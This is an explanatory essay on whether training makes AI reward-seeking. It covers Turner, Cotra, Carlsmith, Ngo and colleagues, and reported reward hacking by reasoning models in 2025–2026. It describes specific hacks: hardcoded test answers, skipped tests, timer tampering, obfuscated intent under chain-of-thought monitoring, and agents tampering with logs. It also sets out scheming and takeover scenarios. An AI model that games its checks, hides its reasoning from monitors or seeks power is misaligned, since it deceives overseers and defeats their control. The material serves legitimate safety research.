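# The training game, reward-seeking AI and the evidence from reward hacking

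## How reward changes a model, and what it leaves open

Some researchers expect advanced AI to be reward-seeking, meaning that it would choose its behaviour according to what it believes its training process scores highly, whether or not its developers wanted that behaviour. The expectation grew out of reinforcement learning, in which developers score a system's behaviour and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In 2022 and 2023, several researchers argued that this method could produce AIs that knowingly pursue high scores, which one of them, Ajeya Cotra, called playing the training game. Since then, people have caught language models cheating on programming tasks, and researchers disagree about whether the cheating confirms the prediction. Much of the disagreement is about what a reward does to a model, which is less than the everyday meaning of the word suggests.

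### From predicting text to earning a score

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first pretrain it by running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting the weights so that the tokens that came next get a higher probability. Nobody scores its behaviour at this stage. The network learns to continue almost any kind of text, including text about how people train AI systems.

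Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The developer gives the model a prompt, the model writes a response, and a grader gives the response a numerical score, called the reward. The grader may be a human rater, a second network that imitates human ratings (a reward model), or an ordinary computer program. An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which training pushes the model to score well. For a chatbot, that is usually one prompt and one response. For a coding model, it can be a long series of reasoning steps, commands and edits that ends when the model submits its code.

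The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which ordinary programs grade a model's answers. One of its examples is a request for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The grader runs the function on three inputs and checks that it returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10. The reward is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit. During training, the model produces several answers to each of many questions, and its weights are adjusted to make the rewarded answers more likely. This is repeated with the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use this training successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

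A function that just looks up 0, 1 and 55 in a table passes those three checks and earns the same reward as a correct one. Programmers call this hardcoding.

### One update, with numbers

Suppose the task is so much harder than Fibonacci that the model's honest attempts always fail. In each episode, the model hardcodes the test answers with probability 0.10 and gets a reward of 1. Otherwise it makes an honest attempt and gets 0.

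Write p for the probability of hardcoding. The network arrives at p by giving each option an internal number, its log-odds score, and comparing the two. If z is the gap between them, then p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and a p of 0.10 corresponds to a z of about −2.197. Training moves z in the direction that raises the expected reward. How far it moves depends on the gradient, the rate at which expected reward rises as z rises:

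gradient = p × (1 − p) × (reward for hardcoding − reward for honest attempt) = 0.10 × 0.90 × 1 = 0.09

A step of size 1 therefore adds 0.09 to z, bringing it to about −2.107 and raising p to about 0.108. This change is small, but the gradient grows as p approaches one half. After ten such steps the model hardcodes about 30% of the time, and after fourteen it hardcodes more than half the time.

Real training software cannot compute the expected reward exactly, so it estimates the gradient from samples. The usual algorithms are called policy gradient methods. Lambert gives their general rule, which is to take the direction in the weights that makes the sampled action more likely and multiply it by a number for how well the action turned out. In the example, a sampled cheat pushes z up by 0.90, and a sampled honest attempt leaves z unchanged because its reward is 0. Since the model cheats in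 one episode out of ten, the average push is 0.09. Many algorithms first subtract a baseline, such as the average reward. An honest attempt then scores slightly below the baseline, so each sampled one makes honest attempts less likely, but the average push is still 0.09.

The gradient can also be zero. If p is 0, the model never tries the cheat, so training cannot reinforce it. And if honest attempts earned the same reward as hardcoding, training would favour neither.

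In a real network, z depends on many weights at once, and the update changes whichever of them helped to produce the cheat. Lambert notes that the simpler algorithms also credit every token of a response equally, including any reasoning the model writes before it answers. The reasoning that led to the cheat therefore becomes more likely next time, whether the model wrote "this is beyond me, a table will do" or "the grader checks only three inputs".

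But the calculation has no term for the model's motive. The same probability and two rewards give 0.09 whether the model's only goal is reward or it is unaware that a reward exists.

### From the model's output to the weight update

Several things happen between the model's answer and the change in its weights:

model's output → test results → computed score → recorded number → weight update

Hardcoding works at the start of this chain. The tests pass, the scoring program runs as its author wrote it, and the recorded number is accurate, but passing no longer shows that the code does what the tests were meant to check. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue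 one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over.

In reward tampering, the model interferes with the machinery that computes or records the reward, for instance by rewriting the scoring program so that it always returns 1. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reserves the term for improper influence on the reward process itself and explicitly excludes gaming. It also includes interference with the information that the scoring program receives, as when a cleaning robot hangs a photograph of a tidy room in front of its own camera. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded worse and worse cheating, from flattering the user's political views to falsifying checklists. They then gave it access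 to a version of its own code, which it could edit to raise its reward.

Tampering is not always easy to distinguish from other specification gaming. If a model deletes a failing test, it has interfered with its grader if the training software computes the reward from that test file, but the deletion doesn't affect the reward if the grader keeps a private copy. Telling which happened requires knowing the set-up. The literature also draws the line in different places. Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as one of the problems within specification gaming, although three of them also co-wrote the paper that separates the two. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives a practical reason for the separation. A badly chosen measure can be fixed by choosing a better one, whereas manipulation of the measuring process calls for a different system architecture.

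People use "reward hacking" loosely for both, which causes confusion. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* defines it in terms of a trained model, the reward function it trained on, and the "true" reward function its developers would have wanted, so nobody can diagnose it from a transcript alone. Byrnes made a similar complaint in *steve2152's Shortform* in 2025. He pointed out that a model that cheats on a paying customer's code is not earning any reward, because no reinforcement learning is going on. He accepted that reward hacking during training might be why the model cheats now, but that is a hypothesis about its history.

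### Three models that would all cheat

Consider three trained models, each of which hardcodes the answers when it meets the difficult task.

One model writes tables of expected outputs out of habit. In training, this was rewarded when a function was hard and the test inputs were visible, and now those conditions trigger the behaviour. The model has no further aim in writing the table, much as a person can type last year's password without deciding to.

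Another model's goal is to make the tests pass. If its table failed, it would look for another way to pass them, perhaps one that never came up in training. Its goal doesn't depend on what happens to the results afterwards, so it would carry on as before if it were truthfully told that nobody would score the run.

The last one wants the score, and the tests matter to it only because it believes they determine the score. If it learned that a reviewer would read the code and penalise hardcoding, it would stop hardcoding. If it could write a 1 directly into the record, it might ignore the tests. It might want the score for its own sake or as a means to something else, and its behaviour on this task would not show which.

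All three get a reward of 1 on the difficult task, and the same update. More training on that task would make each of them hardcode more reliably but would not distinguish them. Their behaviour diverges when circumstances change. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on how training shapes AI motives, argues that the difference matters in practice because a capable AI with a coherent desire for reward has an incentive to get it by inventive means whenever these become available. An AI with a patchwork of motives tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to generalise to pursuing unprecedented strategies competently. A real model may also be a mixture, with a habit in one kind of task and something closer to a goal in another.

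### Turner's thesis

Alexander Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a system trained to maximise reward need not want reward. Turner, who had written his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, says he once believed that it must. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Of the three models above, only the one that pursues the score fits this definition.

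Turner predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above all else. He also thinks that because reward changes the network being trained, it is usually a mistake to read a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is, as people often do. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to see how much of that intuition still seems right.

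In his example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active just before it, which are about spotting, grasping and carrying rubbish. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button. If it seized the button and pressed it, it would train itself to press buttons and would then put away less rubbish. A robot whose decisions come from rubbish-related computations has no reason to do that.

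Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents with high reward by pointing to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced humans, who mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that reliably accompanied reward during training. *Models don't get reward*, a later essay with a similar view, illustrates this with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues on the video game CoinRun. In training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so the reward was the same for going right as for getting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran right.

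The same essay compares reinforcement learning to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, which eventually produces a dog that sits without any dog ever getting a treat. The comparison describes the mechanism fairly, but the essay goes too far when it concludes that a model won't learn the goal "get more reward" because it never sees the reward. A student can work for a mark that nobody ever shows her, as long as she has a belief about the examiner.

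Turner's argument also explains why older work on tampering can sound much more certain. Everitt and colleagues define a reinforcement learning agent as one that optimises a reward signal, and such an agent will often have an incentive to tamper. Turner doubts that training produces agents like this. Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms end up with a reward-maximising policy, but he replies that the theorems' conditions fail in the real world, where no sensible agent tries everything. Behaviour that never occurs contributes nothing to the gradient, so it gets no reinforcement.

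Turner did not claim that reward could never become a goal. If someone eats pizza while thinking "this will be so rewarding", the thought is reinforced along with the eating, and the person gradually comes to care about reward itself. Turner thought this was unlikely to be the usual outcome, because he saw no more reason for an early agent to think about reward than about the colour of a wall. This is the weakest part of his essay when applied to language models, because they have already read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. A thought such as "the grader checks only three inputs" can therefore occur, and be reinforced, from the first episode. Turner said in the essay that he had not yet tried to analyse pretrained language models, and in 2025 he conceded this point while defending his main claims.

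A high score in training does not establish that a model wants the score, but Turner's mechanism does not rule out that possibility. The open questions are which of the three models training produces and what one would have to observe to find out.

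## The arguments of 2022 and 2023 that training produces reward-seeking AIs

Turner's essay appeared in 2022. That same year, Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* gave a detailed argument for still worrying about reward. Cotra argued that companies that kept training more powerful models in the most obvious way would probably lose control of them.

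Cotra's argument has three assumptions. The first, "racing forward", is that companies train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat humanity. The second is that "human feedback on diverse tasks", her name for reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks with human judgements and automatic scores as rewards, eventually produces models that can do frontier research by themselves. The third, "naive safety effort", is that companies work hard to make models behave well from day to day but take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra found it plausible that the training method would scale this far. She adopted the other two assumptions to see what would happen without special countermeasures, not because she believed them. If all three hold, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not.

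### Alex and the training game

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that wants its model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Magma trains Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate people, and finally uses reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing software, answering questions and giving business advice. Human raters mark down anything they recognise as dishonest or harmful. By the end, Alex passes every safety test Magma can set up.

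By then Alex also knows a lot about its own situation and can use that knowledge, which Cotra calls situational awareness. A dog that steals food only when nobody is looking has a little of it. She expects Alex to have at least as much as a literature student who knows how her professor's politics affect her marks. Keeping Alex ignorant would be hard, because Magma wants it to do machine-learning research, which includes designing the training of models much like itself. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, also expect advanced models to have this awareness. A later revision reports that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions on topics such as its architecture and training.

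Raters make mistakes, and a model that understands its raters can get more reward by exploiting those mistakes. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward by hiding this than by reporting it. A modern Alex could get more reward by flattering its raters' political views, or by making a supply chain more efficient from day to day in a way that causes rare, disastrous shortages, which the raters would underestimate. Alex is playing the training game when it makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible to the researchers while knowingly disregarding their intent wherever it conflicts with maximising reward.

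Cotra argues that Magma has trained Alex to follow a strategy that the raters cannot tell apart from honesty and obedience, but that could lead to very different behaviour once Alex has more power. She does not claim that these lies would do much harm in the laboratory, since students, advertisers and politicians do similar things all the time.

### Why penalties change the game

Cotra thinks that penalising Alex when Magma catches it lying isn't enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training consists of 1,000 episodes. In 990 of them, honesty earns the full reward of 1 and a lie earns 0. In the other ten, the rater holds a false belief, so the truth earns 0 and a convincing lie earns 1. A model that is always honest earns 990, and a model that lies only in those ten earns 1,000. If Magma finds and corrects five of the ten, the gap shrinks from 10 to 5. If it corrects all ten, the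 two models tie, so reward still doesn't favour the honest one.

The dishonest model scores higher only if it can identify the episodes where raters would miss a lie. If it also lied in ten episodes where raters would catch it, it would be back at 990. So the argument depends on how well the model can predict detection, and a developer who made detection unpredictable could in principle make honesty the better policy.

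Cotra expects a capable model to predict well, and in a set of *Appendices* on the blog Cold Takes she goes through the usual remedies with this in mind. If Magma hires wiser raters, Alex gains by manipulating them. If Magma stages opportunities to cheat and penalises Alex for taking them, it rewards Alex for working out which ones are staged. For example, Alex might recognise a security flaw because its own research has taught it something about computer hardware that no human knows. It could then be fairly sure that nobody planted the flaw as a test. Magma could also retroactively lower the reward for bad behaviour it discovers later, but Alex could respond by avoiding only the actions that people might later discover.

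Cotra accepts that these remedies would eliminate most ordinary safety problems, such as prejudiced speech or the accidental deletion of a codebase. This is part of her worry, because Magma would then consider the release of Alex responsible.

Ngo and his co-authors describe the same pattern as situationally-aware reward hacking. The model behaves as intended most of the time and exploits flaws in the reward only where it predicts nobody will notice. They expected that early examples might be "crude and easy to detect". Penalties would then remove the crude examples and leave the subtle ones, and supervisors would struggle to tell whether later models behaved better or only hid their hacking better. As a precursor they cite digital organisms, reported by Wilke and colleagues in 2001, that evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them, stopped the unwanted behaviour during the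 evaluation and resumed it afterwards. These were simple self-copying programs, so selection can produce this pattern without anything like a motive.

A fall in detected cheating is therefore weak evidence either way, and Cotra predicted that optimists and pessimists might cite the same observations for years. She said she would take more seriously the idea that training reliably misses the highest-scoring strategy if researchers could correctly predict such misses in many domains. For example, they might show that a pretrained model can recognise red objects, predict that it will approach purple objects even when trained with rewards for approaching red ones, and then find that it does. The CoinRun agent that ran right instead of fetching the coin does not meet this standard, because it lost no reward by running right during training.

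### From exploiting the grader to wanting reward

A model could exploit its raters without caring about reward itself. Ngo and colleagues use the rule of thumb that, other things being equal, the more consistently a goal correlates with reward, the more likely a model is to learn it in training. They describe three ways this could produce goals that developers don't want.

A model may learn an unintended goal if its reward is wrong in the same way across many tasks. For example, if raters often reward answers that match their own false beliefs, the model may learn the goal of being as convincing as possible. A model may also learn to pursue something that happens to accompany reward. Many tasks require resources, so it may come to pursue resources for their own sake.

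The route that leads to reward-seeking is fixation on feedback mechanisms, in which the model's goal concerns the physical process that delivers the reward, such as making the number the supervisor records as high as possible. Situationally-aware reward hacking could lead to this. The model reasons about how its grader works, finds an exploit and scores well, and the update then strengthens both the reasoning and the exploit. If this happens on coding, essay and research tasks, the exploits will differ, but reasoning about the grader will have raised the score on all of them.

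Ngo and colleagues add that fixation could in principle occur even with a flawless reward function, because a model can get a high score by tampering with the record. Fixation of this kind is less likely where the record is too well protected for a model to try tampering, whereas a model has a chance to exploit flaws in the raters' judgement in every episode.

Some people hope that a model will learn an aversion to cheating while it is still too naive to cheat well, as children learn not to steal. Cotra replies in her appendices that a pretrained model, unlike a child, has read enough that it might adopt the policy of maximising reward almost immediately.

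The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to Turner's essay a year later in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He agrees that reinforcement learning does not settle what goals, if any, a model ends up with, but he finds it natural to favour the hypothesis that a goal-directed model will learn goals close to reward, for two reasons. First, such goals lead to high-scoring behaviour, especially once the model understands its situation. Second, developers can find and penalise goals that easily diverge from reward. For example, if a model has learned to follow its curiosity, they can put it in a situation where curiosity scores badly.

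Both reasons support the idea that training produces goals close to reward, but many goals fit that description, including making tests pass and getting a high score.

### Four engineers

Carlsmith sorts goal-directed models by what they pursue, and compares them to engineers at a widget company. A model that Carlsmith calls a training saint pursues the rewarded goal itself, like an engineer who wants to make exactly the widgets the company rewards. Another kind of model has learned a different goal but scores well anyway, like an engineer who prefers a slightly different design that happens to do well in performance reviews.

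The remaining two aim at the reviews. One just loves good reviews. Its AI equivalent is a reward-on-the-episode seeker, which values some part of the reward process for the current episode as an end in itself. The other wants good reviews for what they bring. Carlsmith calls an AI a schemer if it seeks reward as a means to power for itself or for other AIs later.

An example in which Magma rewards a model for collecting gold coins shows the difference between the first two. If every gold object in training is a coin, nobody can tell whether the model wants coins or gold. When gold cupcakes appear and are easier to reach, the training saint still goes for the coins, while the model that wants gold takes the cupcakes. A reward-on-the-episode seeker also goes for the coins, unless it finds an easier way to get the reward.

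Carlsmith objects that Cotra's definition of the training game does not clearly separate wanting the coins from wanting the reward for getting them. He argues that without this distinction, one cannot describe a reward function that specifies the right goal, because the goal would always be reward itself. The two also lead to different behaviour, since only a model that wants the reward will hack it.

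That last claim holds only when the reward is for the right thing. If a developer rewards a coding model for passing visible tests, passing the tests is the rewarded goal, and a training saint will hardcode the answers. Carlsmith admits that the reward process and the thing it rewards can quickly become hard to tell apart.

Reward-on-the-episode seekers may also want different things. One might want its sensors to show a good result, another a high rating from the reward model, and a third a large number in a database. Carlsmith expected them to behave quite differently from one another in new situations. Alex Mallen later used the term "fitness-seekers" for a wider class that also includes AIs that want training to reinforce them or developers to deploy them.

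### Takeover and the end of the episode

In Cotra's story, Magma eventually connects hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to the internet to do research. The copies work so fast that Magma's staff are like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that has happened since. The staff still assign rewards, but they have to base them on crude signs such as rising profits.

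Cotra argues that seizing control eventually becomes the best way to maximise reward, on almost any interpretation of "maximise reward". If Alex wants a high number in a database, it can take over the data centre, edit the number and defend it. If it wants particular people to enter the number, it can coerce them. If it wants people to believe that it is doing well, it can fabricate everything they see. A failed attempt would earn a large penalty, which would teach Alex to wait until it could succeed.

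Cotra thinks Alex could quite plausibly want something other than reward, and she expects a takeover in that case too. Whatever Alex's goals are, it can probably pursue them better if humans cannot shut it down or retrain it. The main exception would be an Alex that really wanted to keep humans in charge. But that Alex would still have had to deceive its raters to get the highest reward, so it would have behaved in the laboratory just like an Alex with any other goal. Training would therefore have given the goal of keeping humans in charge no particular advantage.

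Carlsmith's main correction is to distinguish wanting reward on this episode from wanting as much reward as possible for all time, which he thinks Cotra's discussion does not do clearly enough. Training does not directly penalise a model for ignoring what happens after the episode, so a model could want the first without the second. Suppose that episodes last a week and that no takeover could succeed for at least six months. A model that wants only reward on the episode then has no reason to help prepare a takeover, and it would have a reason to report another AI's plot if doing so could earn it reward this week.

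Developers cannot find the length of an episode just by calling some unit of training an "episode". Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which simple agents chose each day between taking a reward of 1 and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If training responded only to the current day, the agents would learn to take the 1, and with ordinary policy gradient methods they did. But some agents trained with Q-learning, another common algorithm, learned to give the 10 to the next day's agent almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm was supposed to ignore rewards on later days.

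Very long tasks and Magma's retroactive penalties also weaken the reassurance. If developers change old rewards, a model may learn to care whether anyone ever edits its score, which would give it a reason to seek lasting power so that it could protect the score indefinitely.

The same limit applies to Cotra's argument about other motives. An AI that wants to satisfy its curiosity only until the episode ends gains nothing from a coup after that. Her conclusion requires goals that extend beyond the episode, which are also the goals that could make an AI a schemer. Ngo and colleagues argue that a model with such goals would seek high reward in training because people would then be more likely to trust and deploy it, and because training would be less likely to change its goals.

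Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a model would be scheming, meaning that it would be performing well in substantial part to gain power later. The estimate is for a goal-directed, situationally aware model that is somewhat better than human and trained by standard methods on varied long tasks. He says the number comes from his gut. It is not an estimate of how likely reward-seeking is, and he thinks evidence for reward-on-the-episode seekers would make scheming less likely.

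### Honest tests

Carlsmith proposes telling these models apart with honest tests, in which researchers truthfully offer a model something it might want and see whether it takes it. In a trap, by contrast, they deceive the model, for instance by staging a false opportunity to escape. To test honestly for reward-seeking, researchers could give a model control over the process that assigns its reward, or place it in an episode where dishonesty really will earn reward and give it good evidence of this.

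A reward-on-the-episode seeker should accept, because the offer contains everything it wants and it has no later plans that exposure could spoil. A schemer is harder to tempt, because researchers don't know what it wants. They might offer it a secure computer cluster to use as it likes, but it may want something the cluster can't provide. Even if the offer appeals to it, it may expect to gain far more by behaving well until it can escape.

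Tests of ability should similarly distinguish reward-on-the-episode seekers from schemers. Carlsmith's example is a request to hack a computer so that a blue banana appears on its screen. Anyone can check whether the banana is there, so a reward-on-the-episode seeker has good reason to try its best, while a schemer might deliberately fail to hide what it can do.

Honest tests can still mislead researchers. The model has to believe the offer, which is harder if the same researchers have been setting traps. The offer also has to include the part of the reward process that the model cares about. If a model wants training to reinforce its behaviour, and the researchers plan to train the bad behaviour away as soon as they see it, the model has nothing to gain from the test. A clever schemer could also pose as a reward-seeker, since researchers find reward-seekers less alarming. And if researchers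 tell an obedient model that deception will earn reward, it may take this as a request to deceive.

The three works suggest different things to look for:

| Work | What it would lead one to observe | What would help to separate reward-seeking from a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Penalties remove the cheating that raters can detect. Cheating continues where the model expects to get away with it. | The model changes its answer on learning that a different grader will score the same task. A model that pursues the developers' intended goal would not. |
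| Ngo and colleagues | Early hacking is crude and later hacking is subtle. Hacking strengthens reasoning about how the scoring works. | The model abandons the task when it can edit the recorded score. A model that only wants its tests to pass would leave the record alone. |
| Carlsmith | Reward-on-the-episode seekers accept truthful offers of reward for bad behaviour. Schemers accept less reliably. | The model takes reward now and gives up influence after the episode. A schemer would often do the reverse. |

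## Reward hacking in reasoning models and the dispute over what it confirms

In 2025 the argument shifted from hypothetical models to real ones. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer or act, and much of their training uses automatically graded tasks. Before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, tried it on programming and research tasks. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) quotes METR's finding that between 1% and 2% of o3's attempts contained some reward hacking.

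METR published a longer account that June, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, by Sydney Von Arx, Lawrence Chan and Elizabeth Barnes. It reported that o3 hacked in under 1% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of mostly software tasks, but in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of hard problems in AI research. METR thought the rates probably differed because RE-Bench lets the model read the code that will score it.

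One RE-Bench task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data) without changing the script's behaviour. o3 hacked this task in every run. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports the same outcome in all ten baseline runs of an independent attempt. Its author suspected that o3 had misunderstood the task. The author then added a sentence saying that o3 couldn't just copy the reference model and had to train its own, but o3 hacked the task as before.

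In another task, the model has to write a faster program for a calculation on a graphics chip. The scoring code runs a slow reference solution and then the model's solution, checks that the answers match, and gives a better score for a shorter time. In one attempt, o3 wrote a program that found and returned the answer the reference solution had already computed. It described this as a "cheating route" in a code comment. Later in the same attempt, it tampered with the time measurement, which let it record any duration.

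When METR asked o3 whether solutions like these were what the user wanted, it said they were not. This answer makes it unlikely that o3 had misunderstood the task, and the behavior resembles the part of Cotra's training game in which a model knowingly disregards what its developers intended. But a model can answer such a question correctly afterwards without having considered it while working, and it can know that a hack is unwelcome without caring about reward.

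### Hacks during training

OpenAI had already seen hacks appear during training. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes a training run of what was then the company's most advanced reasoning model. The model had to edit a codebase so that the code passed all its unit tests, which are small automatic checks.

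Two hacks spread to nearly every training task. One exploited a bug that let the model exit before all the tests had run. The other sent the testing software a signal to skip a test. Each time the team fixed the bug behind a hack, the rate of that hack dropped quickly.

Other hacks worked only on particular problems. The model wrote empty placeholder functions where the tests checked little, read the test files to extract the expected values, and decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution. In one case it observed that the tests checked only one function and that a real solution would be hard. It considered how to "fudge" the problem, then made the checking function always return true.

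The update rule would produce the two widespread hacks whether or not the model had a motive, because a trick that works on nearly every task gets reinforced on nearly every task. The problem-specific hacks are harder to explain as habits, since a habit of skipping tests wouldn't lead a model to decompile a file that somebody forgot to delete. A general tendency to look for whatever will make the tests pass explains them better.

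Baker and colleagues also tested a version of the 2022 prediction that penalties would leave the subtler cheating in place. They had a second model, GPT-4o, monitor the first for hacking. It caught 95% of the two widespread hacks when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it could see only the actions and outputs. In a separate experiment, they trained a weaker model with the monitor's verdict on its chain of thought as part of the reward. A little of this training helped, but with more of it the model kept cheating and stopped writing down its intention to do so.

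This fits what Cotra and Ngo's group expected, although it required no scheming. If the monitor penalises a sentence about cheating while the tests still reward the cheating, training makes the model less likely to write the sentence and more likely to cheat.

### How things have stood since

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. Five of them don't involve code. A customer-service agent can send its rating link to friendly customers and not to angry ones. An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it. In a data-entry task, one of the instruction files is empty, and the model can invent an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented one after reading the scoring program and seeing that it checked only the format.

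Every leading model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4, from xAI, did so the most, and the two Claude models the least. These models date from 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how the newest ones behave.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. The trained model gamed more in every pair, with a relative increase of 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Since these models had trained on mathematics and code, the difference suggests that they learned something specific to coding and something that carried over to new tasks. The researchers could not determine whether the models generalised from hacks that had earned reward in training or picked up a style of reasoning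 that leads to hacks.

Telling a model not to use the specific exploit brought the rate close to zero in a sales setting, where the model could log invalid sales to meet a quota. The instruction had a smaller effect in the two settings where one of the unit tests was wrong and code could pass it only by treating it as a special case. A developer would also rarely know in advance which exploit to forbid.

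*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, reports that cheating is still quite common when AIs work for a long time on very difficult tasks. A far larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked for six days at OpenAI's offices, trying to understand what the agents had done and why, and describe this work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated computing environment, had used an unauthorised message board.

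According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a universal cheat for ExploitGym, the tasks they were being scored on, within four hours. They then spent days jointly researching how to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Cotra, writing for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), called the incident "a major warning shot". One can share that judgement about danger without deciding whether the agents wanted reward.

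### The case for fitness-seeking

The 2025 essay on sophisticated hacking argues that older systems found hacks by trying things at random, whereas recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then cheat on purpose. It suggests that reinforcement learning teaches persistence and a willingness to try unlikely solutions, and that flawed rewards directly reinforce some hacks. Better models can also carry out hacks that earlier models could not.

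Alex Mallen asks what motive would explain such behaviour. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), he says signs of "reward-seeking-like motivations" are starting to appear, but he thinks a model that wants reward is only one kind of fitness-seeker. Fitness here means the tendency of a pattern of thought to survive training and shape how the deployed model behaves. A fitness-seeker wants that survival, or something that closely leads to it.

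The reward-on-the-episode seeker is the familiar member. Another wants high return on its current action. Return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, with later ones usually counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose a model takes three actions and gets a single reward of 1 at the end, with γ equal to 1. Each action then has a return of 1, so a model that pursues only the return on its current action behaves just like one that pursues reward over the whole episode. If the reward instead arrives after the first action, with no later reward, the other two actions have a return of 0, and the two kinds of model can behave differently. A third kind of fitness-seeker aims to be deployed, even if that means giving up reward now.

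Mallen gives two reasons why selection might favour fitness-seekers. First, a goal that applies everywhere gets reinforced on every kind of task, unlike a habit that is useful only on some. Second, a schemer also has such a goal, but it needs the extra reasoning that it should seek fitness only for as long as this serves its long-term plan. Training may never use that reasoning, so it might fade. Mallen accepts that a patchwork of narrower motives could score just as well, and he says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

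He also distinguishes fitness-seeking from rote reward hacking, such as when a model hardcodes answers to faulty tests because it learned to do so. He suspects that models that hack by rote are less dangerous, because they are less ambitious and may act coherently only in familiar circumstances. By this standard, much of the hardcoding people reported in 2025 does not count as evidence for fitness-seekers without further evidence of what drove it.

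Later in 2026 Mallen was less strict. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists hardcoding alongside training on the test set and playing down problems. It says such misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. His more useful criterion is novelty, because a model that finds new ways to cheat was probably looking for ways to score well. He also expects a model that cares only about the current episode to make brazen attempts to rescue a failing run, since it has no later chance.

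Mallen describes four ways in which this could end in catastrophe:

- **Potemkin work:** AIs produce safety research that looks good wherever people can check it and is poor elsewhere, so that developers trust plans they shouldn't.
- **Instability:** one copy of a model takes up an ambitious long-term goal during its work and spreads it to other copies, for example through shared memory.
- **Manipulation:** other AIs or people who want power offer fitness-seekers what they want in return for help against the developers.
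- **Outcome enforcement:** very capable fitness-seekers disempower humans because force has become the most reliable way to secure even a modest goal.

The first assumes the least about motive. Mallen himself points out that AIs could do poor work on hard-to-check problems simply because training gave them little useful feedback on those problems.

### Turner's reply

After many people asked Turner whether reward hacking had refuted his 2022 essay, he drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed. He then decided that the essay had never been about this kind of behaviour, and he explained why in December 2025.

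Turner separates specification gaming from reward optimisation, in which an AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting its reward function to return the largest possible number. He says that people have observed "basically pure specification gaming". Commenting earlier on similar examples, he said that the AI was optimising for passing the tests, which he considered a problem, but that it did not say it wanted to pass them to get a high reward.

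His main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an Anthropic experiment in which a model could edit its own code to raise its reward. By Turner's count, Claude altered its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was plainly broken. This is consistent with his earlier prediction that trained systems wouldn't care to tamper.

The result is good evidence against the idea that the model wanted reward above all else and saw the edit as a way to get it. It is weaker evidence about later models, because the experiment predates reasoning models trained at length on graded code. Researchers disagree about which part of the result matters. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite the experiment as one of several showing that rewarding some hacks can lead to more harmful ones.

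Turner conceded that pretrained models already have a concept of reward, and he dropped his 2022 argument that reward-seeking would have to develop before a system had that concept. Language models are also trained on many stories in which clever AIs seek reward, and may imitate them. He therefore considers reward optimisation more likely than he used to, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

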